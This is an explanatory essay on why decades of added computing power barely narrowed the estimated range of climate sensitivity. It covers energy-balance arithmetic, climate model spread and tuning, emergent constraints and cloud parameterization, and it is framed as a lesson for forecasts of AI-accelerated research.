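# Limits on how much added computing sharpens scientific answers, and what they mean for AI-accelerated research

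## Climate sensitivity, its estimated range and the growth of computing since 1979

Climate sensitivity, also called equilibrium climate sensitivity, is the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after the amount of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. Svante Arrhenius published the first calculation of it in 1896. In 1979 a study group in the United States estimated it at between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, and in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the international body that reviews climate research, gave the same range. Over those 34 years computers became, by a rough estimate, millions of times more powerful, and climate scientists used as much of that power as they could get. The range narrowed in 2020 and 2021, mainly because researchers combined several kinds of evidence.

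AI systems now do a growing share of researchers' work, and some forecasters expect this to speed up science enormously, including alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Climate science is relevant to these forecasts because it has a long record of what happens when one research input, computing, keeps growing and the others don't keep pace. The same pattern won't necessarily hold for AI, because AI adds thinking, while supercomputers added arithmetic. How far the comparison holds depends on why the estimated range of climate sensitivity stayed wide.

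### Forcing, feedback and the energy balance

The climate scientists Sherwood and Forest (2024), in *Can uncertainty in climate sensitivity be narrowed further?*, sum up the planet's heat budget in one equation:

C dT/dt = F − λT

T is the change in global mean temperature from its starting point, and C is the heat capacity of the climate system, most of which lies in the ocean. F is the radiative forcing, which is the change in Earth's energy balance caused by an outside factor such as carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. λ is how much more energy the planet sheds for each degree it warms.

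Suppose carbon dioxide doubles overnight. F jumps to about 4 watts per square metre while T is still zero, so all of the extra energy goes into heating the ocean, land and air. As the planet warms it radiates more to space, λT grows, and the imbalance shrinks. Warming stops when λT equals F. Setting dT/dt to zero then gives the equilibrium temperature change, T = F/λ, and for doubled carbon dioxide that is the climate sensitivity:

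climate sensitivity = (forcing from doubled carbon dioxide) / λ ≈ 4/λ

Scientists know the numerator fairly well. λ is less certain because it depends on feedbacks, which are changes caused by warming, such as changes in clouds, that increase or reduce the warming. Without feedbacks, doubling CO2 would warm the world by a bit more than 1 °C, according to Hausfather (2018), in *How scientists estimate ‘climate sensitivity’*, an explainer for the climate news site Carbon Brief. That corresponds to a λ of somewhat under 4. A sensitivity of 3 °C requires a λ of about 1.3, so feedbacks have to cancel roughly two thirds of the extra heat the planet would otherwise shed for each degree of warming.

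Water vapour amplifies warming the most. It is a greenhouse gas, and warmer air holds more of it, an increase that satellites have measured. Melting snow and ice also add to warming by uncovering darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. The effect of clouds is harder to estimate because they can either add to warming or offset it. More low cloud would reflect sunlight and offset some warming, while a rise in the height of high clouds would trap extra heat. If cloud shifted from the tropics towards the poles, where sunlight is weaker, clouds would block less sunlight. The make-up of a cloud also matters, because droplets block sunlight better than ice crystals do.

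Because the equation divides by λ, these uncertainties widen the range more at the upper end. For example, an estimated λ of 1.33 gives a sensitivity of 3 °C. If that estimate could be off by 0.4 either way, a true λ of 1.73 would put the sensitivity at 2.3 °C, which is 0.7 °C below the estimate, while a true λ of 0.93 would put it at 4.3 °C, which is 1.3 °C above. Modest uncertainty about clouds can therefore leave a long tail of high values.

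C governs how long the warming takes but does not appear in the formula for sensitivity. At first, temperature rises at a rate close to F/C whatever the value of λ, which is one reason a few decades of measured warming are less useful for estimating the eventual warming than one might hope. The equation is also a simplification because, as Sherwood and Forest point out, C changes as heat mixes deeper into the ocean, and λ can differ between a planet that is still warming and one that has settled.

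### What a climate model computes

Researchers build climate models to estimate λ from physics. The method goes back to the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, who in 1922 proposed dividing the atmosphere into a grid of cells, each with its own pressure, temperature and wind, and calculating from the laws of physics how each cell affects its neighbours. Modern models divide both the atmosphere and the ocean into many layers of cells covering the globe. The computer calculates the new state of every cell, then uses the result as the starting point for the next step. According to *Climate Modeling*, a page on the educational website Windows to the Universe, simulating a century takes about 1.75 million half-hour steps, each covering thousands to millions of grid points. The equations cannot represent anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud, so modellers use an approximate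 formula called a parameterization.

To find the climate sensitivity of a climate model, researchers double the carbon dioxide, let the simulated planet warm, and work out where the temperature settles. The result depends on everything else in the program and isn't set in advance, so two careful teams can get different answers.

### The assessed range from 1979 to 2021

The 1979 estimate came from a request by the White House science office to the National Academy of Sciences. Nine scientists under the meteorologist Jule Charney met for five days that July at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and produced the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), known as the Charney report. The more realistic models gave a warming of 2 to 3.5 °C. Charney and colleagues attributed this spread partly to gaps in physical understanding and partly to the need to reduce the problem to a size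 that "even the fastest available electronic computers" could handle.

The group went through the known processes that might counteract the modelled warming, such as an increase in low or middle cloud, and judged them weaker than the amplifying effect of water vapour. It then settled on 3 °C "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". The outer limits of this range were wider than the models' own and came from the group's judgement of what the models might have missed. Sherwood and Forest call this an admirable precedent. The group also suspected that earlier work had underestimated how much heat the deeper ocean could absorb, in which case the warming would arrive decades late.

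The IPCC, which dates from 1988, took the range over. Its six main assessments have given these figures:

| Year | Assessment | Range (°C) | What the range meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 1.5–4.5 | Estimate of 3 °C with a "probable error" of 1.5 °C; no stated probability |
| 1990 | IPCC, first | 1.5–4.5 | Best estimate 2.5 °C; likelihood undefined |
| 1995 | IPCC, second | 1.5–4.5 | Carried over; likelihood undefined |
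| 2001 | IPCC, third | 1.5–4.5 | Carried over; no confidence level |
| 2007 | IPCC, fourth | 2.0–4.5 | "Likely": a probability above 66% |
| 2013 | IPCC, fifth | 1.5–4.5 | "Likely": a probability of 66% or more |
| 2021 | IPCC, sixth | 2.5–4.0 | "Likely" in the same sense; best estimate 3 °C |

The last column changes more than the numbers do. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) describes how earlier reports handled uncertainty. In 1990 the models ranged from 1.9 to 5.2 °C and most lay close to 4 °C, but the newer ones came out lower, so that year's report chose a best estimate of 2.5 °C. It did not define how likely the true value was to fall inside the report's stated range. The 2001 report repeated the range and again assigned no confidence to it. The 2007 report was the first to give "likely" a numerical meaning for this quantity. It was also the first since Charney to change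 the limits, raising the lower one to 2 °C.

In 2013, more evidence widened the official range by bringing its lower end back down. Estimates from the measured warming since the 19th century had often come out below 2 °C, lower than those from models and from past climates. RealClimate (2020), a blog written by climate scientists, says the range widened because there was not yet a quantitative explanation of why the historical record seemed to point so low. The 2021 figures, which *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* takes as its target, followed a 2020 assessment that considered all the main lines of evidence together.

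The range may have stayed the same for so long partly because of the IPCC's rules. Sherwood and Forest note that the IPCC may only review published research, not carry out its own, which limited its ability to combine conflicting results statistically. As conflicting estimates accumulated, successive panels repeated the same range. The unchanged range may therefore understate how much scientists had learned.

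Comparing computing with the range of results from different climate models is more direct, because a committee's caution does not affect that range. Modelling centres now run the same experiments in a shared programme, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Its fifth phase supplied the models for the 2013 assessment, and by Hausfather's count their sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.7 °C, with an average of 3.1 °C. Sensitivities in the sixth phase, which was ready in time for the 2021 assessment, ran from about 1.8 to 5.5 °C. In a later update of the same explainer, Hausfather put around 35% of the new models above 4.5 °C, the top of Charney's range, and 18% above 5 °C.

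The lowest and highest values are a crude measure of spread, because a larger collection of models tends to contain more extreme ones, and the 1979 range of 2 to 3.5 °C came from very few models. Still, the ranges do not appear to be converging. *What to expect when you're expecting a better climate model*, an essay from the climate blog Metamodel, compares all six IPCC generations of models and finds that the spread did not decrease as the models improved and, if anything, increased in recent decades. In 2021 the IPCC responded to this spread by leaving the newest models' sensitivities out of its direct evidence and showing them only for comparison.

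### How much computing grew, and where it went

Numerical weather and climate science is about as old as the digital computer. Before then, Richardson had tried his method by hand, spending six weeks on eight hours of weather over western Europe, and the air pressure he computed rose far beyond anything ever observed. In 1950 Charney's team at Princeton ran a forecast on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. According to the American Institute of Physics' history of climate modelling, the grid had 270 points about 700 km apart, and a 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours, much of it spent printing and sorting punched cards. Five years later Norman Phillips built the first general circulation model on a machine with five kilobytes of memory. By 1965 Syukuro Manabe and colleagues had a model with nine atmospheric layers, but it covered only one hemisphere, to save computer time, and left out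 the continents.

Manabe's group worked in the laboratory that became the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), a US government centre in Princeton that has kept a record of its computing power ever since. *Climbing down Charney's ladder* (Balaji, 2020) plots that record relative to the IBM 701 of the 1950s. Computing power grew exponentially for decades and has recently begun to level off. Balaji, who worked at GFDL, links the long growth to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a given area of silicon doubles every 18 months. Doubling at that rate from 1979 to 2013 gives an increase by a factor of more than six million. This figure is only an order-of-magnitude guide to the growth in computing power, because transistor counts don't directly measure useful arithmetic and laboratories also bought larger machines.

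Most of the added computing power went into finer resolution. Around 1990 many models used grid boxes about 500 km on a side, according to Windows to the Universe; by the second IPCC report the boxes were 250 km, by 2001 about 180 km, and by 2007 typically 110 km. The *Metamodel* essay puts the current generation at about 50 km. Vertical resolution also increased, from ten atmospheric layers in 1990 to about thirty in 2007. However, the IPCC's 2007 report notes that after 1990 researchers usually ran century-long simulations at the previous generation's resolution and kept the finest grids for short ones.

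Refining a climate model's grid quickly uses up added computing power. *Regional Climate Models* (2008), a set of slides from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, explains that halving the width of the boxes multiplies the work by eight, because the model needs twice as many points in each horizontal direction and twice as many time steps. By this rough arithmetic, going from 500 to 110 km multiplies the work by about 94, and tripling the layers brings the factor to about 280. Computing power that doubled every 18 months would have grown about 2,600-fold over the same 17 years, leaving only about a ninefold increase for everything besides resolution. Even after the nearly 300-fold increase in work, the boxes were still 110 km wide, far too coarse to represent a cloud.

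The rest of the added computing went to more processes and more runs. The models of 1979 and most of those in the 1990 report placed a simulated atmosphere on a "slab" ocean, a layer of water with no changing currents. Later models included a moving ocean. In 2007 the IPCC listed further additions since 2001, mainly in the treatment of aerosols (fine airborne particles), land surfaces and sea ice, along with better parameterizations. Repeated runs also use a lot of computing. Balaji estimates that a typical set of experiments on how a model responds to disturbances takes on the order of 10,000 simulated years, and that developing and testing the model can take a further five times that amount.

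Many of these additions, Balaji writes, were empirical rather than derived from first principles, and were often curves fitted to observations that covered too little area or too short a time. Each brought its own adjustable numbers, some with no measurable counterpart in nature, so a more complete model could also have more ways to be wrong. Balaji credits the decades of added detail with tremendous leaps in understanding, but also finds that the field failed to advance on some aspects of the problem for decades. Balaji traces most of those failures to how models represent small-scale phenomena such as clouds, which Charney's group had already named as a major unknown.

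### Dessler's objection

Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, disputes the premise that the uncertainty stayed the same. He told Hausfather that Charney's group was ignorant of a great deal about the climate and that its estimate of its own uncertainty was "way, way too small". On this account, the 1979 range should have been much wider, and four decades of research did reduce the real uncertainty. The improvement went unseen because scientists were also learning how much they had underestimated their uncertainty. Dessler even thought one could argue that the range current in 2018 overstated the remaining uncertainty.

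Much of the record fits Dessler's view that Charney's group was overconfident. The group based its 1979 range on two early models and physical intuition. By the 2010s, the same range summarised estimates from many models, from measured warming and ocean heat, and from climates of the distant past, and the IPCC had assigned it a probability. The later range was better supported because it had survived several independent checks, although its limits were the same. No one can now establish how wide the 1979 range should have been. The best estimate in 2021 was 3 °C, exactly Charney's figure. This counts against the view that the group was badly wrong, but it does not refute Dessler, because a group can be overconfident and still land near the right answer.

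The objection is stronger evidence of progress in climate science than of the benefits of computing. Computing did contribute, since researchers need models to interpret the historical record and past climates as well as to simulate the future. But the progress that Dessler describes came largely from new kinds of evidence and better judgement about error. The objection also does not explain the spread among models. Faster machines acted most directly on that spread, yet later generations of models agree no better than earlier ones.

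Three obstacles largely explain why added computing has not narrowed the estimated range of climate sensitivity further. Modelling teams use approximate formulas for clouds and other processes smaller than a grid box, a practice called parameterization, and each team's choice of formulas affects the sensitivity its model produces. Running the same model more often does not reduce structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the model's form is right. Faster computers also do not speed up the accumulation of observations that could settle the question, such as those of a slowly warming ocean and of ancient climates.

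## Why more model runs do not remove errors the models share

Faster computers let researchers run a climate model more often, which helps with some kinds of error far more than others. Sampling error comes from having too few runs or data points. Simulated weather is chaotic, so two runs that start from almost identical states soon diverge, and a single run may be unusually warm or cold by chance. Averaging more runs shrinks this error. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the right values for a model's adjustable numbers, such as the humidity at which cloud starts to form in a grid box. Researchers explore it by rerunning the model with different values.

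Structural uncertainty, the doubt about a model's form, is harder to explore. As Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues explain in *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020), modellers can usually defend several formulas for a process too small for the model's grid to resolve. Every run of a model uses the formulas its builders chose, so more runs cannot show what results other formulas would have given.

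### A formula for the error that remains

Suppose researchers average n runs to estimate climate sensitivity. The typical size of their error is

total error = √(b² + s²/n)

Here b is the bias, the gap between the truth and the average of an endless series of runs, and s is the scatter of single runs around that average. If b were 0.7 °C and s were 1.0 °C, values invented for illustration, one run would have a typical error of 1.22 °C. Averaging a hundred runs would reduce it to 0.71 °C, and averaging a million would reduce it by less than another hundredth of a degree, to 0.70 °C.

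After a million runs, the scatter in the average is s/√n, or 0.001 °C, but the answer is still off by 0.7 °C, so a researcher who looked only at the scatter would greatly underestimate the error. Researchers can't find b from the runs alone, because every run is off by the same amount in the same direction. They have to compare the model with something outside it. Hurricane forecasters can make this comparison with every storm, and Williamson and colleagues describe how forecasters can use many storms to find which formulas predict best and rebuild their models accordingly. Climate modellers have only one planet to compare their models with, and its warming is still under way.

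The formula applies when the runs scatter independently and share a bias that stays the same as n grows. Repeated runs of one unchanged model nearly meet these conditions. For a collection of different models, n can be the number of models, b the error they all share, and s the spread of their individual errors. It is then doubtful that those individual errors are independent, because some models resemble each other. If the individual errors of any two models have a correlation of r, the term s²/n becomes s²(r + (1 − r)/n), which never falls below rs². If r is 0.3, thirty models reduce the scatter only about as much as three independent models would.

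Modellers can lower b by replacing a faulty formula, or by refining the grid until they no longer need the formula. Either may take a great deal of computing, but that computing is used to change the model. Running the old model more times does not change b.

### Thousands of versions of one model

At the start of 2005, the largest published set of runs with a complex climate model contained 53 runs, according to openDemocracy. That January, Stainforth, Aina and colleagues (2005), in *Uncertainty in predictions of the climate response to rising levels of greenhouse gases*, reported on 2,578 runs totaling more than 100,000 simulated years. More than 90,000 people in over 140 countries had signed up for their project, climateprediction.net, to run a version of the UK Met Office's climate model on their own computers when the machines were idle.

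The team varied six numbers in the model's treatment of clouds and rain, including how fast ice falls, how fast cloud water turns into rain, and entrainment, the mixing of surrounding air into a rising plume. Experts on the formulas supplied two or three plausible values for each. Every computer ran one combination through three 15-year phases. The first calibrated the heat flows in a simplified ocean, the second simulated a climate with unchanged carbon dioxide, and the third doubled the carbon dioxide. Fifteen years is too short for the warming to finish, so the team fitted a curve to estimate where it would level off. They discarded unstable runs and averaged those that differed only in their starting conditions, which left 414 versions of the model. Six of these cooled when carbon dioxide doubled, a known fault of the simplified ocean, so the team excluded them too.

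The sensitivities of the remaining versions ranged from 1.9 to 11.5 °C. Most were near 3.4 °C, the value for the unaltered model, but 4.2% were above 8 °C. This one model's range was more than twice as wide as the range across all the models in the IPCC's 2001 report. Fifty times as many runs had widened the known range, because earlier researchers had not looked at most of the combinations.

Comparison with today's climate did not rule out the extreme versions. Stainforth and colleagues checked each version against observed annual averages of temperature, air pressure, rainfall and two kinds of heat exchange between sea and air. All of them did about as well as other centres' leading models. The variables were standard for judging a model, but the test was lenient, since a model can reproduce today's averages and still respond wrongly to warming.

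The figure of 4.2% depends on which numbers the team chose to vary and how far, so it is not the probability that the real climate sensitivity exceeds 8 °C. When the team left out the versions with altered entrainment, none of the rest had a sensitivity above 8 °C. When it instead left out those with an altered threshold for turning cloud into rain, the share above 8 °C rose to 4.9%. The team concluded that it could not give an objective probability distribution.

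The extra runs did show how changes to the model's numbers act in combination, which a few dozen runs could not have shown. A method that needs fewer runs is to change one number at a time and add up the effects on λ, the extra heat the planet sheds per degree of warming. When the team checked this shortcut against the full runs, it gave sensitivities that were systematically too low, and more than a fifth of its predictions missed by over two standard errors. Researchers therefore have to run the combinations to find their effects.

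But there are too many combinations to run them all. The project planned to vary 21 adjustable numbers, and three values for each would make about 10 billion versions. *Tuning Earth System Models Without Integrating to Statistical Equilibrium* counts 1,065 parameters in the settings file of one recent atmosphere model. Baker and Roe's slides, *Why is climate sensitivity so unpredictable?*, put a later total at more than 200,000 runs and 27 million simulated years. Varying the numbers in one model's formulas also leaves the formulas unchanged, however many runs there are.

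### Shared simplifications and errors that cancel

Comparing models from different centres samples some of the structural uncertainty, because the teams choose different formulas. But nobody designed the collection to cover all the defensible choices. Williamson and colleagues warn that many of the models share code, and that all of them may omit the same process.

Limited computing power can force all modelers to make the same simplification. Ghil, Chekroun and Simonnet (2008), in *Climate Dynamics and Fluid Mechanics*, give the example of the air above sharp temperature fronts in the ocean, such as the Gulf Stream. A model would need a grid of 20 km or finer to capture how strongly the ocean affects that air, but the century-long simulations of the time had grids of 100 km at best. Those models severely underestimated the effect, so averaging their results could not have corrected the error.

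Ghil and colleagues also suggest a mathematical reason why better models may not converge. A set of equations is structurally unstable if a tiny change to it can alter the character of its solutions. If the equations of climate have this property, two models with nearly identical physics could keep producing different results. The suggestion is speculative, and the paper only begins to test it, using a very simple mathematical system.

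Climate models can agree on total feedback while disagreeing about its parts. Huybers (2010), in *Compensation between Model Feedbacks and Curtailment of Climate Sensitivity*, examined 12 of the models behind the IPCC's 2007 report. Their spread implied a 95% range for climate sensitivity of 2.1–5.5 °C. The models with stronger cloud feedback tended to have weaker feedbacks from water vapour and from snow and ice, which kept their totals close together. When Huybers removed this offset, the range widened to 1.9–8.0 °C. The narrower range is the right one to use if the offset is real physics, but it overstates certainty if the offset comes from the way teams build and adjust their models.

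### Tuning to the warming already observed

Some of the adjusting is deliberate. Modellers call this tuning, and they usually do it to keep the simulated planet at a realistic temperature. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020), in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model*, are unusually frank about tuning for another purpose.

In 2013 the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg finished a version of its atmosphere model that corrected several programming errors. The team soon found that the model's climate sensitivity had doubled, from 3.5 to about 7 °C, because low clouds over the tropics now dissipated quickly as the simulated planet warmed. The previous model had already warmed more than the real world did over the 20th century, so the new one was bound to overestimate the warming even more. The team did not want to put the errors back, so it decided to tune the sensitivity down to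 about 3 °C and discussed rejecting any value above 4 °C.

The usual way to measure a model's sensitivity takes weeks or months, because the ocean has to settle first. The modellers used a shortcut that ran overnight. They simulated ten years with the atmosphere alone, repeated the simulation with the sea surface 4 °C warmer everywhere, and estimated the sensitivity from the change in the planet's heat balance. This let them try one change after another and see how each affected the estimate. The entrainment rate in shallow convection had the largest effect. It is closely related to the parameter behind the highest values in climateprediction.net. The finished model had a sensitivity of about 2.8 °C.

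The average of a hundred runs of the tuned model follows the observed warming very well. This match is not independent evidence for a sensitivity of 2.8 °C, because the team had lowered the model's sensitivity to get it. Mauritsen and Roeckner add that the target of 3 °C reflected the group's collective experience in 2014 rather than an elaborate calculation.

It is hard to say how common this is. In a survey of 23 modelling centres, 35% called 20th-century warming an important target during development, while 30% said they did not consider it. Modellers can also adjust the forcing. The description of NASA's GISS-E2.1 model reports that, in the last round of tuning, developers set the cooling that aerosols cause through clouds at 1 watt per square metre.

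Because aerosols cool the planet, a model can combine a high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling and still match the observed warming. Mauritsen and Roeckner tried this in a simple model with two layers of ocean. With a sensitivity of 7 °C, it warmed about 0.5 °C too much. Raising the peak aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 watts per square metre corrected the total warming but made the model too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. The timing of past warming therefore limits how much aerosol cooling can offset a high sensitivity, though it does not rule out smaller offsets. Two models that match the past in different ways can diverge in the future, as carbon dioxide keeps rising and aerosols do not.

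Modelling centres may also have discarded models that warmed too much. Mauritsen and Roeckner found fewer high climate sensitivities in the two earlier generations of models than random variation in the feedbacks would produce. They list this as one of several possible explanations, and note that their own experience supports it only anecdotally.

### The latest models, and an ice age that came out too cold

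High climate sensitivities are more common in the latest generation of models than in earlier ones. *Causes of higher climate sensitivity in CMIP6 models* (Zelinka, Myers and colleagues, 2020) traces the increase mainly to low clouds outside the tropics. As the planet warms, these clouds lose more cover and gain less water in the newer models, so the planet reflects less sunlight. *U.K. Community Earth System Modeling for CMIP6* also identifies clouds and their interaction with aerosols as the most common reason, but finds no single cause that fits every model.

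Flynn and Mauritsen (2020) calculated that the average sensitivity rose from 3.2 to 3.7 °C. Zelinka and colleagues describe the increase as statistically insignificant, so it could be due to chance. Mauritsen and Roeckner see evidence of a systematic shift in how the whole field represents clouds outside the tropics. If they are right, many models shifted together, and we cannot tell from their average whether the shift made them more accurate.

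According to *Correlation Between Cloud Adjustments and Cloud Feedbacks*, the spread widened because an offset between two effects disappeared in the latest generation of models. In the previous generation, models with a stronger feedback from clouds' reflection of sunlight tended to have a weaker forcing from carbon dioxide. The two partly cancelled, so the earlier models agreed more closely than their separate feedbacks and forcings justified.

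Researchers can check a model's high climate sensitivity by simulating a past climate, as they did with the American model CESM2. The conference abstract *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2 through simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum* gives the model's sensitivity as 5.3 °C, compared with 3 to 4 °C for its predecessors. Researchers ran CESM2 under the conditions of the Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, when the air held less greenhouse gas and ice sheets covered much of the northern continents. The simulated planet cooled by more than 11 °C, while reconstructions from ocean sediments and other natural records put the real cooling at about 6 °C.

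To find the cause, researchers swapped older and newer cloud formulas in and out of the model. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* attributes the excess cooling to new formulas for how ice forms and for other small-scale processes inside clouds. Removing an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals and calculating the cloud processes in shorter time steps eliminated most of the excess cooling. The shorter steps required more computing, so added computing was part of the fix. But more runs of the original CESM2 would have repeated the same excess cooling, and researchers needed evidence from a different climate to detect the error.

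The ice age is an imperfect test, however. *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates* finds that the climate responds more strongly to ice-age conditions than to today's warming, because the ice sheets concentrate the cooling in regions where feedbacks amplify it. Modellers whose simulations match the ice age still have to work out how its feedbacks differ from those of a warming world.

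### Emergent constraints

Researchers have also tried to use the disagreement among models as evidence. They look for a measurable feature of today's climate, X, that correlates across models with an uncertain future quantity, Y. They plot Y against X, with one point per model, and fit a line. Then they measure X in the real world and read the matching Y off the line. Williamson and colleagues call the result an emergent constraint, because the relationship emerges only from the whole collection of models.

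The method works well for the feedback from melting snow, whose strength varies nearly threefold across models. The same melting happens every spring on a smaller scale, and satellites can measure its effect. Models with a strong spring effect also have a strong long-term one. This relationship has held across three generations of models, and there is a clear physical reason for it, since melting snow exposes dark ground in both cases.

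Climate sensitivity is much harder to constrain in this way, because it combines many feedbacks. With a few dozen models and thousands of observable quantities, some quantities will correlate with sensitivity by chance. If a researcher tests 100 quantities that have nothing to do with sensitivity, about five will pass the usual 5% significance test. Shared code makes this worse, because closely related models count as separate data points without adding much information.

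A relationship may also hold in one generation of models and weaken in the next. *Emergent Constraints on Regional Cloud Feedbacks* compares 22 models from the previous generation with 21 from the latest. In the older models, only tropical cloud feedback tracked climate sensitivity closely, and it accounted for about half of the variation in sensitivity. In the newer models, cloud feedbacks in several regions tracked it closely. A constraint based on tropical clouds could therefore have looked sound in the older models but missed much of the variation in the newer ones.

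Different constraints can also support opposite conclusions about climate sensitivity. *Muted extratropical low cloud seasonal cycle is closely linked to underestimated climate sensitivity* uses the change in low cloud between winter and summer over the oceans outside the tropics. High-sensitivity models better reproduce the strong summer decline in satellite observations, which suggests that climate sensitivity is too low in the low-sensitivity models. The ice-age simulations, however, counted against one of the most sensitive models.

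The probabilities from such a fit rest on the assumption that the real climate lies about as close to the line as the models do, which nobody can check from the models alone. If every model leaves out the same process, the real climate may lie well off the line, and a precise measurement of X would then give a precise but wrong answer. In the error formula, the method can reduce s without changing b. Williamson and colleagues still think the approach is promising if researchers start from a physical reason for the relationship and test it on models they did not use to find it. They also warn that emergent constraints may make future models agree more closely. If teams adjust their models to match the constraints, that agreement will not be independent evidence for the constraints.

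### Would a smaller error in the feedbacks narrow the range?

Roe and Baker (2007), in *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?*, proposed a more basic reason why the range had stayed wide. They argued that even a much better understanding of feedbacks would hardly narrow it. A commentary in the same issue of *Science* was titled *Call Off the Quest*. If Roe and Baker were right, neither faster computers nor better researchers would have helped much.

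Their argument uses the same energy balance as before, written as

ΔT = ΔT₀/(1 − f)

ΔT is the climate sensitivity, and ΔT₀ is the warming without feedbacks, about 1.2 °C. The feedback factor f is the share of the planet's extra heat loss that feedbacks cancel. With f at 0.65, ΔT is 1.2/0.35, or 3.4 °C. As f approaches 1, the denominator, 1 − f, approaches zero, so a given error in f changes ΔT more when f is large. Near f = 0.65, an error of 0.01 changes ΔT by about 0.1 °C.

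Roe and Baker assumed that f has a normal distribution, and for illustration gave it a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.13, values typical of climate models. One standard deviation either way gives sensitivities of 2.5 and 5.5 °C, with a long tail above. They then varied the standard deviation and found that the probability of a sensitivity just above the IPCC's range, between 4.5 and 8 °C, hardly changed. They concluded that foreseeable progress in understanding the underlying processes would not greatly reduce the uncertainty.

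The table shows the results of their formula for four values of the standard deviation. The probabilities exclude values of f at or above 1, which would mean runaway warming.

| Standard deviation of f | Sensitivity one standard deviation either side (°C) | Width (°C) | Probability of 4.5–8 °C | Probability above 8 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.2–8.0 | 5.8 | 19% | 12% |
| 0.13 | 2.5–5.5 | 3.0 | 20% | 6% |
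| 0.10 | 2.7–4.8 | 2.1 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.065 | 2.9–4.2 | 1.3 | 10% | 0.1% |

Halving the error in f from 0.13 to 0.065 shrinks the range of sensitivities by more than half. It also halves the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C and almost eliminates values above 8 °C. The claim holds only for the measure that Roe and Baker chose, and only for larger errors. When the error falls from 0.20 to 0.10, the range narrows by nearly two thirds, but the probability of a value between 4.5 and 8 °C stays nearly constant because about as much probability moves into that interval from above 8 °C as moves out of it to below 4.5 °C.

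Hannart, Dufresne and Naveau (2009) made this objection in general form in *Why climate sensitivity may not be so unpredictable?* They showed that the spread in sensitivity is proportional to the spread in f when errors are small, and usually grows faster than that when they are larger. In their view, the apparent insensitivity was a mathematical artefact of measuring uncertainty by the probability of a fixed interval. They accepted the other half of the argument, that strong feedbacks magnify small errors. This makes research on feedbacks more valuable, because each reduction in the error of f brings a magnified reduction in the range.

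A second objection concerned the formula itself. Zaliapin and Ghil (2010), in *Another Look at Climate Sensitivity*, pointed out that it treats feedbacks as equally strong however much the planet warms. They added a term for feedbacks that change with temperature:

ΔR = (1 − f)ΔT/λ₀ + a(ΔT)²

ΔR is the forcing, about 4 watts per square metre, and λ₀ is the warming per watt without feedbacks, about 0.3 °C. The number a measures how fast the feedbacks weaken as the planet warms. When f equals 1, the first term is zero and ΔT is √(ΔR/a), which is finite. They argued that the simpler formula gives infinite warming at this point because it leaves out the second term, which matters most there.

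The mathematics is right, but its importance depends on the size of *a*. Roe and Baker (2011), in *Comment on “Another look at climate sensitivity” by Zaliapin and Ghil (2010)*, collected values from published model studies, which ranged from about −0.06 to 0.06. Zaliapin and Ghil had used 0.1 and more in their illustrations. Even if *a* is 0.06 and *f* is adjusted to keep the central estimate at 3.4 °C, an error of 0.13 in *f* gives a range of 2.6 to 4.9 °C. That is less lopsided than 2.5 to 5.5 °C, but the upper side is still longer. In some models *a* is negative, which lengthens the tail.

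Zaliapin and Ghil (2011), in *Reply to Roe and Baker's comment on "Another look at climate sensitivity"*, disputed how these values were calculated. They also shifted their emphasis to the assumption that errors in f are broad and symmetric, noting that a narrow distribution of f would not produce the long tail. Roe and Baker have the stronger argument about nonlinear terms, at least for the amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would probably cause. But Zaliapin and Ghil's point about a narrow distribution agrees with the table and supports the case for studying feedbacks.

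Roe and Baker also predicted that the next IPCC range for climate sensitivity would not differ greatly from the one in the 2007 report, and the 2013 range was slightly wider. The 2021 range was narrower, at 2.5 to 4.0 °C compared with 2.0 to 4.5 °C in 2007. With ΔT₀ at 1.2 °C, the 2007 range corresponds to f between 0.40 and 0.73, and the 2021 range to f between 0.52 and 0.70. The interval for f shrank by 46% and the interval for sensitivity by 40%, which is close to the proportional relationship Hannart and colleagues described.

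In the figures that Roe and Baker used, clouds contribute most to the error. In one of their two sets of models, the standard deviation of f was 0.12 for clouds, 0.04 for water vapour combined with the change of temperature with height, and 0.02 for snow and ice. If these errors are independent, they combine to 0.13. Halving the cloud error alone would reduce the total to about 0.075 and narrow the range of sensitivities to between 2.8 and 4.4 °C. Eliminating the errors in all the other feedbacks would reduce the total only to 0.12.

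## Clouds too small for the grid, and the cost of resolving them

Clouds account for most of the error in the feedbacks because climate models cannot simulate them directly. A low cloud may be only metres across, while the grid boxes of most climate models are tens of kilometres wide. At each level, a box has a single set of average values for temperature, humidity and wind. The parameterization for clouds uses those averages to estimate how much cloud the box contains and how the cloud affects sunlight, heat and rain.

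### How a formula stands in for low cloud

Take a box over the cool ocean off California, in a layer where the relative humidity averages 90%. Cloud forms where the air reaches 100%, so a box with perfectly even humidity would have none. Real air is patchy, though, and some of it will be saturated. A simple formula for how much, which several climate models have used, is

cloud cover = 1 − √[(1 − H)/(1 − H₀)]

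H is the average relative humidity of the box, and H₀ is the average humidity at which cloud starts to form. With H₀ set at 80%, an average humidity of 90% gives a cloud cover of 29%. Other formulas estimate how much water the cloud holds, how many droplets it contains, how fast they grow into rain, and how much dry air mixes in from above. The model uses these numbers to calculate how much sunlight the cloud reflects and how much heat it traps. It then updates the temperature and humidity of the box and repeats the calculation for the next time step.

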